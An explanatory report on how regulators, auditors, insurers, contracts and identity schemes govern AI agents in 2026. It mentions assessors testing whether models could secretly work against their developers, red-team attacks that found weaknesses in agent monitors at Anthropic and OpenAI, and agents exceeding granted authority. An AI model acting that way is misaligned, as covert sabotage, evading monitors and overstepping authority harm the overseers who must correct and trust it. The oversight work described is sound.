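On 30 October 2026, the CMA, FCA, ICO and communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement through their shared forum, the DRCF. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Its central point, quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), is that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

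The four regulators followed this with a joint letter to ministers on 16 November. According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), they want firms bringing personal agents to market to approach regulators early, meet the applicable requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements. An update that lets an agent read a new data source or act with less supervision can change which rules apply, even if the agent's purpose stays the same.

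The CMA had already published guidance in March, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under it, businesses are responsible for an agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in its 2026 summary, but the underlying law is.

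Regulators can secure changes without a formal order, as the CMA did with Muse, the personal agent Meta launched on 24 November. Meta changed its UK terms to make them fairer after several weeks of talks with the CMA, according to the regulator's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant*.

Meta's US terms cap its liability at $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud, according to a Politico comparison reported by Elbalad News (2026). The UK terms have no cap and require Meta to use reasonable skill and care. However, UK consumer contracts include that standard automatically, and no court has yet applied it to harm caused by an AI agent.

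The FCA had less success. Its head of innovation, Colin Payne, said Meta had declined to test Muse in the regulator's sandbox, a supervised trial with real customers (Media Drum World, *Meta's Muse AI shopper*, 2026, citing WIRED). Such tests normally take weeks or months to prepare, and Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. The sandbox is voluntary, so Meta could launch anyway.

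In a test that did go ahead, an agent bought nine small pizzas through Lloyds Bank under a mandate that capped its spending per transaction and per month. The agent received no account security details. Muse's users might have gained similar protections. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such cap built in, although Meta says the customer must approve each purchase.

The FCA has much stronger powers over firms that carry out regulated activities. Depending on what an agent does, its provider may need authorisation for payment services, credit broking or financial advice. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how autonomous their agents are and what controls they need, including in a crisis.

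Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks, and remain responsible even when an outside company supplies the agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work, censure them publicly or prosecute. Managers may oversee agents more carefully when their own careers are at risk than when the only penalty is a fine that shareholders pay.

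The FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Reports of near-misses could reveal a weakness before customers lose money. These reports are likely to be useful soon, since 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered a full survey by the FCA and the Bank of England had deployed agents.

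These duties can affect companies the FCA doesn't regulate. The FCA has told financial firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. A British wholesaler's bank might therefore ask for proof of the invoice agent's authority and payment limits.

The ICO's rules cover many more ordinary deployers, because almost every business handles personal data. The regulator expects companies to build privacy into consumer agents from the start and to be able to demonstrate their compliance at any time (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*). Serious breaches of data protection law can bring fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

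The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. It has acknowledged open questions, such as how to keep data secure when an agent's access keeps changing. Meanwhile, Meta has agreed to a scheme for monitoring and reporting on Muse that the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) describes as voluntary. The ICO can use its legal powers if the scheme reveals a breach, but it depends partly on Meta for early information.

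### FINRA's expectations of US brokers

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, also applies existing rules to agents. Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or make multi-step decisions that are hard to trace.

The report suggests that firms monitor what agents can access, decide where a person must be involved, record agents' actions and restrict what they can do. These suggestions create no new legal duties, but FINRA already requires its members to supervise their business under written procedures, and it can inspect their records. A broker whose agent placed unauthorised trades would have to explain why its supervision had failed, and FINRA could fine, suspend or expel the broker.

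### The EU's two laws and their dates

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers. Its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. One requires providers to design any AI system that deals directly with people to make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules.

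The stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, were also due in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Deployers will then have to monitor these systems, assign trained people to oversee them, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Paying supplier invoices is not on the high-risk list, so the wholesaler would face these duties only if it used an agent for something like recruitment.

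The Product Liability Directive works through civil courts and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, so an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

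The directive protects individuals who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data. The olive oil supplier could not use it, because it is a business and its loss was purely financial. Britain may move in the same direction, since the Law Commission has proposed including software in the definition of a product, according to Elbalad News.

### US state laws on the largest developers

New York, California and Illinois have adopted laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The Paypers reports that New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. They must also publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation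 and $3 million for later ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of whether developers comply. Auditors could catch failures like those Anthropic and OpenAI missed in their own tests.

None of the three laws requires an ordinary deployer to limit its agents or report their mistakes. A developer might have to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but nobody would have to tell the states about the wholesaler's $36,000 contract. For a dispute like that, the supplier would have to negotiate with the wholesaler or go to court.

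## What auditors, insurers, customers and staff can demand

A company can come under pressure even without a lawsuit or a regulatory investigation. Auditors can refuse it a certificate, insurers can refuse it cover, customers can buy elsewhere, and staff can stop cooperating. The food wholesaler and the vendor of its invoice agent would mostly face pressure from auditors, insurers and customers. Companies that develop the most advanced models also face outside assessors, who work inside the company and publish some of their findings.

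### How an auditor checks for unauthorised actions

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). One of its requirements, B006, is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", which is too broad for an auditor to check directly. The standard therefore breaks each requirement into controls that leave evidence. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the full list. Applied to the invoice agent, the controls most relevant to its limits would look like this:

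| Control | Evidence for the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the agent to approved services (B006) | Network and access settings | The agent can reach the invoice archive but not the payroll system |
| Raise an alert when it goes further (B006) | Monitoring records | Ana Ruiz, its owner, gets a message if it tries to open the payroll system |
| Validate tool calls (D003) | Configuration of the payment tool | The tool rejects a supplier who isn't on the approved list |
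| Cap transactions (D003) | Configured limits | $2,000 per invoice and $15,000 a day without approval |
| Log tool calls (D003) | Records of attempts and results | The log shows both refused and completed payments |
| Have outsiders test tool calls every three months (D004) | Test report | A tester tries to make the agent pay $2,500 on its own |

Some of the strongest protections are optional. Under B006, a company may add a sandbox or check each tool call against a policy before it runs, and under D003 it may require human approval for sensitive operations. Joshi and colleagues point out that B006 sets an objective but lets the company decide how to enforce it at runtime. Two certified agents may therefore have quite different protection.

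An audit can confirm that the $2,000 ceiling works, but not that $2,000 is the right amount. AIUC leaves that decision to the organisation using the agent. It warns that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the product safely. For example, the wholesaler could buy a certified agent and then give it access to an entire mailbox. AIUC also recommends reassessing an agent after any important change, so raising the payment ceiling to $5,000 should prompt another review.

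### Who issues the certificate

Outside auditors examine the controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and then decides whether to issue the certificate. The compliance firm Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the others.

Fieldguide holds an AIUC-1 certificate, and its own platform supports AIUC-1 audits. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. The later statement is more accurate, because a test covers only the attacks that someone thought to try.

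Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* identifies a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor chooses its auditor and which agent the audit covers. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. By contrast, the accountants' professional body oversees SOC 2, an older report on a vendor's general security controls.

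AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, but the strength of that incentive depends on how many certified agents it insures and how much of each loss it pays. If it gave a weak certificate to an agent it didn't insure, it would risk only its reputation. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and acknowledges that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". AI companies had a similar problem when several relied on the same contractor to isolate their tests.

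### How premiums could reward limits

*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes tying premiums to safety standards and certification, much as car insurers give discounts for careful driving. For example, the approval step considered earlier costs the wholesaler $200 a year and cuts its expected yearly loss from $360 to $72. If an insurer adds 50 percent to the expected loss for costs and profit, the step lowers the yearly premium from $540 to $108, which saves the wholesaler $232 after paying for the step.

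Without that discount, insurance could make the wholesaler less careful. The wholesaler would pay the same premium with or without the approval step, and the insurer would pay for the loss. The insurer therefore needs a way to verify that the step exists and stays switched on.

AIUC's submission proposes measures for monitoring risk in finance that could also help set an insurance premium. They include the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions, the sensitivity of the records it can read, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. The wholesaler's daily limit gives an insurer a usable figure, since it caps unapproved payments at $75,000 over five working days. The insurer could make cover conditional on that limit. A ban on making promises by email would be much harder to price.

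Insurers also need enough claims data to judge how much a limit reduces losses. Suppose each agent has a 1 percent risk of a loss per year, and the approval step cuts that to 0.2 percent if it works. An insurer covering 100 agents would have about a 37 percent chance of a year without claims if the step had no effect (0.99¹⁰⁰), and about an 82 percent chance if it worked (0.998¹⁰⁰). A year without claims is therefore weak evidence that the step works. With 1,000 agents, the insurer would expect about ten claims if the step had no effect and two if it worked, a difference it could probably detect. But vendors may have changed the underlying model by then, which would make the old data less useful.

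Sharing information about incidents would help insurers. AIUC wants financial institutions to classify incidents and near misses in the same way, and to record which control prevented or limited the loss. Insurers could then learn from cases where an approval step stopped a payment, even though nobody made a claim.

Shared models create a different problem. Weil and colleagues expected most agents to run on a few general-purpose models, so that one model's failure could affect many businesses at once. Consider 1,000 insured agents, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $36,000 loss:

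| | Failures are independent | One flaw makes every agent fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Typical year | About ten claims | No claims |
| Bad year | More than 20 claims, or $720,000, less than once in 500 years | 1,000 claims, or $36 million, once in 100 years |

The average cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer must be able to pay $36 million. It may charge much more, limit how many users of one model it covers, or refuse cover. Giving the wholesaler a discount for its approval step wouldn't remove this risk if the other customers had no such step.

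An insurer can also protect itself with an exclusion, a clause that removes certain losses from a policy. If the wholesaler's policy excluded every loss caused by AI, the wholesaler would have to pay for its agent's mistakes, which would give it a reason to be careful. But the insurer would no longer have a reason to inspect the agent or reward good limits, and if the wholesaler couldn't pay, the injured supplier would bear the loss. A narrower exclusion, such as one for payments made after someone switched off the daily total, would preserve the insurer's pressure on the wholesaler to keep its limits in place.

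Some potential losses may be too large for developers to insure. Weil and colleagues mention damages of hundreds of billions of dollars if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed. They recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and higher punitive damages for catastrophic risks that insurers can't cover. Neither proposal would matter much to a wholesaler whose agent can lose $15,000 a day.

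### What customers can put in a contract

The wholesaler is also a customer of its agent's vendor and can ask for terms before it signs. AIUC's suggested terms for financial institutions include audit rights, notice of changes, and arrangements for continuity and exit. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

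The wholesaler could turn this advice into four terms:

- The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, instructions or tools, and lets the wholesaler test the new version.
- It provides the results of each quarterly test, including failures that it has not yet fixed.
- After an incident, it hands over the relevant tool calls, permissions, approvals and results within two days. AIUC recommends relying on such records instead of a model's written reasoning.
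- When the contract ends, the vendor cancels the agent's credentials and returns the wholesaler's records.

A small wholesaler may not get these terms, because the vendor can insist on its standard contract. At least one major AI provider already makes business customers responsible for its AI's mistakes. A large bank has more bargaining power and a stronger reason to use it. In April 2026, three US banking regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as Joshi and colleagues note, but still holds banks responsible for governing those systems.

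Large customers can also make demands of companies that no AI regulator supervises. A supermarket chain that buys from the wholesaler could require proof that the invoice agent can't disclose the chain's prices to other customers. The wholesaler might worry more about losing that account than about any AI-specific law. But contract terms protect only those who negotiate them, so the supermarket's terms wouldn't help the olive oil supplier.

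### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Customers rarely see how a developer trains its models or tests them internally. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements that give outside assessors a closer look:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with access similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
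| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports, with confidential information redacted |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Selected versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with confidential information redacted |
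| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, documents and researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a detailed definition | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR, a non-profit, has the broadest access at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's team has company hardware and office space, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent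 chez Anthropic*. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier can publish without approval but don't get employee-like access.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because Anthropic chose METR and a bank can't choose its regulator. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says six people can't audit a leading AI company. They can still find serious problems in the areas they have time to examine.

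In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but redactions limited how much detail it could give. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. METR could publish an uncomfortable conclusion, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

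Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors pay for its work, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. This makes METR less dependent on any one company's money, but it still depends on the companies for access.

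OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they meet. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms Apollo published support much of the criticism.

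Under those terms, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

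OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to make the assessments deeper over time. The lack of standards is a wider problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

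Even limited access can expose weaknesses in the controls on agents. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found several new vulnerabilities at each company. These results are better evidence of what assessors can contribute than the promise of deep access. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators had only six days on site at OpenAI and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

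### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of commitments by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Under it, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as part of its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a six-week study of alignment tests is much narrower than an audit of a company's controls, and the Accord doesn't cover ordinary deployers such as the wholesaler.

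### Whether staff can speak to assessors

Employees can tell an assessor which records to request and which official explanations to doubt. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had disclosed in their open letter, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which it announced the following month.

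The researchers dispute this. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups.

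The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged breach, and the researchers may not know all of the company's evidence. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who discloses secrets, even to a trusted assessor. But if staff don't know which disclosure got their colleagues dismissed, they may avoid legitimate conversations too.

OpenAI's current rules don't remove that uncertainty. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps when they know whom to ask for, but it does little to protect someone who wants to report a problem without management knowing. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

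Employees can also put pressure on a company together, because a tenth of its workforce is harder to replace than three researchers. Wang, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and estimated that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at the leading AI companies.

The wholesaler's staff have less bargaining power, because the wholesaler could replace most of them, but they often know how a limit works in practice. Ben, the clerk, could tell an auditor that he approves 60 payments an hour without opening the invoices, which the approval log might not show. The wholesaler should confirm in writing that he may tell an auditor this privately, and list the records he may share, such as payment logs with suppliers' bank details removed.

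## Making agents identify themselves to outsiders

Auditors, insurers and business customers know whose agent they are dealing with, but a website's operator often can't tell whether a visitor is a person or an agent, let alone who is responsible for it. The identity that the food wholesaler gives its invoice agent doesn't help, because only the wholesaler's own systems recognise it.

Suppose the agent visits the olive oil supplier's online shop to download invoices. The supplier may welcome this but want to keep out agents that copy its prices or try stolen passwords, so it needs a way to tell the agents apart.

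### What a website can do without proof

Browsers and other programs usually send a line of text naming themselves, called a user-agent string, with each request. If an agent gives its real name there, a supplier's site can let it in, slow it down or block it. But a program can send any name, so one that copies prices can identify itself as an ordinary browser. Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid, but a program can ignore it.

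Sites therefore look for other signs, such as the network address a request comes from or a pace too fast for a person. Suppose the shop has 1,000 visitors, of whom 100 are agents, and its filter catches 80 percent of the agents but wrongly blocks 2 percent of the people. The filter lets in 20 agents and blocks 18 customers. If 60 of the agents proved who they were, the filter would have to find only the other 40 and would miss eight, but it would still block the 18 customers.

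An agent that works inside a customer's own browser is especially hard to detect because it uses the customer's network address and login.

### How a signed request works

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than a name. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard the IETF published in 2024, lets a program sign a web request. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers have drafted for the IETF, applies this standard to automated visitors. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

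1. The agent's vendor creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the private one.
2. The vendor publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent wants to open a page in the supplier's shop, its software assembles a short text. This includes the shop's domain name, the location of the vendor's directory, an identifier for the key, the signature's start and expiry times, and a tag that states its purpose.
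4. The software signs the text with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
5. The shop gets the public key from the directory, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and checks that the signature matches and is still valid.
6. The shop applies its own rules. It might let agents from known vendors download invoices, and refuse other automated visitors.

A thief can't use the signature at another shop, because it covers the original shop's domain name. But a thief who intercepted the request could send it to the same shop again before the signature expired. To prevent this, the software can include a nonce, a random value that the shop accepts only once.

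A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's private key signed the request. It doesn't show that the agent works for the wholesaler, that Ben, the clerk, asked for the invoices, or that the agent will behave well. A fraudster could set up a website, publish a key and sign every request correctly. So the shop also needs a list of vendors it trusts, and it still needs its filter to find agents that don't sign.

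### Visa's credential for shopping agents

Payment networks have more power over agents than most websites do, because an agent can't pay by card without the network's cooperation. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth and works alongside Visa's system for giving agents payment credentials.

The invoice agent pays by bank transfer, so this protocol wouldn't cover it. But suppose Ben uses a shopping agent to buy printer paper with a company card:

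1. The agent's provider joins Visa's programme, and Visa makes the provider's public key available to shops.
2. Ben adds the card and confirms that he is entitled to use it. The agent receives a payment token, which stands in for the card number, and Ben can set conditions such as a spending limit.
3. While the agent compares products, it signs its requests with a tag for browsing. At the checkout it uses a different tag, for paying.
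4. Each signature covers the shop's domain and the particular page, along with the time, an expiry time and a nonce.
5. The agent can attach a signed record that helps the shop recognise Ben as an existing customer, and another with payment details. Both repeat the nonce from the request, so nobody can move them to a different request.
6. The shop checks the signatures and submits the payment. Visa and the bank that issued the card can still refuse it.

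This saves each shop from having to investigate every provider. A shop can turn away agents that aren't in the programme, or let them browse but not pay. The signatures can't show whether Ben wanted 50 boxes of paper or five, so the spending limit still matters. Visa's role also gives it considerable influence over which agents can shop.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A provider has little reason to identify its agent if it expects websites to block the agent. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity went to court over such a case.

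Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, according to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither worked, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

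Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says the court thought Amazon would probably win because Perplexity lacked Amazon's permission, whether or not customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. The order never took effect because stays suspended it during Perplexity's appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

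Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals. Amazon called Perplexity's Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's case page, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*

On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. When a user asks the Assistant for a product, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then sends the requests to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that Perplexity had not accessed them.

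The Assistant couldn't be the one accessing Amazon's computers either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In the court's view, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

The court added that Amazon's interpretation could expose users to criminal liability, and that courts should interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. That evidence included a complaint that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price.

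The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the decision. It argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that make helpful tools.

The decision is narrower than its most quoted phrase suggests. The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, and sent the case back for further proceedings. It also left open whether a company might be liable if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted a website directly. Many business agents run on a company's servers rather than in a user's browser. If the vendor's servers ran the invoice agent and contacted the supplier's shop directly, the vendor couldn't rely on the argument that worked for Perplexity.

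The ruling fits the idea of traceability because it attributes the Assistant's access to the user. But it doesn't help Amazon find out which visitors are using an agent.

### What the decision leaves to contract and technology

The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users accept. The supplier's shop could likewise require customers to use only agents that sign their requests, and close the accounts of customers who don't comply. Other claims remain possible, including trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with a company's servers.

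LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's site, shows that contract claims can succeed where claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) fail. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting the data and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

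Amazon may have a harder case than LinkedIn did. HiQ itself had broken LinkedIn's agreement, but the footnote concerns Amazon's terms for its users. Amazon would need to show that Perplexity had also agreed to terms, find another legal claim against it, or take action against its own customers.

The law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer, in comments added to a post by McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If websites can forbid tools by contract, people may face legal risks for not checking the terms of every site they visit. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman also expects websites to claim more power than they need.

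Websites can use technical measures without going to court. Ropes & Gray recommend bot detection, limits on how fast visitors can make requests, and rules on user-agent strings. These measures work best alongside contract terms. A filter may detect an agent that ignored the terms, and the terms give the site a clear reason to suspend the account. A site still can't enforce its terms against an agent it mistakes for a person.

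California is giving public bodies some similar powers. From 1 January 2027, an AI system may not request public records in its own right, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). A person may use an agent to make requests if the number and frequency are consistent with ordinary human participation. Agencies may use certain tools to check whether AI is behind a request. The limit on volume can stop a flood of requests even when an agency can't prove that an agent sent them.

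### Estonia's proposed agent code

Estonia wants to make agents recognisable across its digital services. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that Estonia would be the first country to issue personal identification codes to AI agents. The Estonian Government's announcement, *Prime Minister Michal*, described agents with limited powers acting for people or companies. For example, one agent might only be allowed to view data, while another could make payments up to a set amount. People would not have to give an agent access to everything.

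Critics objected to treating agents like people. The lawyer Peeter P. Mõtsküla wrote that agents "need collars, not passports", according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes and responsibility will stay with humans*. Anni Lehari, who leads Aruait, a state innovation project on agents, told the broadcaster that agents would not get personal codes after all. She said the codes underpin trust in Estonia's digital state and that it would be unwise to tie them to a technology with such an uncertain future.

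The government's bill would instead let people register an additional code for an agent, and a central database would show which agent acts for whom. The bill is meant to distinguish a person's own actions from an agent's, and to make the agent's actions secure, verifiable and linked to a particular person, according to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026). The plan is for traceability and would place no duties on the agent itself.

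Estonia's plan to register AI agents has become narrower. At first, both individuals and companies were to register agents, and one person could have several. Now only private individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. A food wholesaler, for example, would not be able to register its invoice agent, and someone with one agent for tax returns and another for phone bills would have to choose which to register.

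Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, submitted 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argues that registering an agent achieves nothing unless it can also prove its identity as securely as a person with an Estonian identity card. If people gave all their authority to an agent with weaker protection, he says, the whole system would become less secure. He also objects that the government wrote the bill before it had a technical solution.

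The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications supports the bill's general direction but not its current text. It wants certainty that the person using an agent remains responsible for it. The Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate also criticised the bill, and no ministry approved it by the deadline.

Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, replies that legal changes often hold up innovation, so it makes sense to start with the law while technical work continues. Registration would be voluntary and impose no obligation on any person or service provider. If secure authentication for agents proves too difficult or expensive, the government can drop the plan with little loss.

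Her reply answers the worry about cost better than it answers Ansper's. Until agents have secure authentication, a service can't verify that the agent using a code is the one registered to it. Voluntary registration also won't reveal agents whose users prefer to hide them.

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. According to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), it would amend the Public Information Act and needs parliament's approval to become law. Vahtras hoped to change the law by the end of the year, but the government had not yet chosen the technology. Aruait has a budget of €1 million and runs until the end of 2028, so a working system may take much longer than the legislation.

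### The case for registers and shared infrastructure

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that debates about AI focus too much on which rules to adopt and too little on the institutions that make rules workable. Her proposals include registering and identifying autonomous agents.

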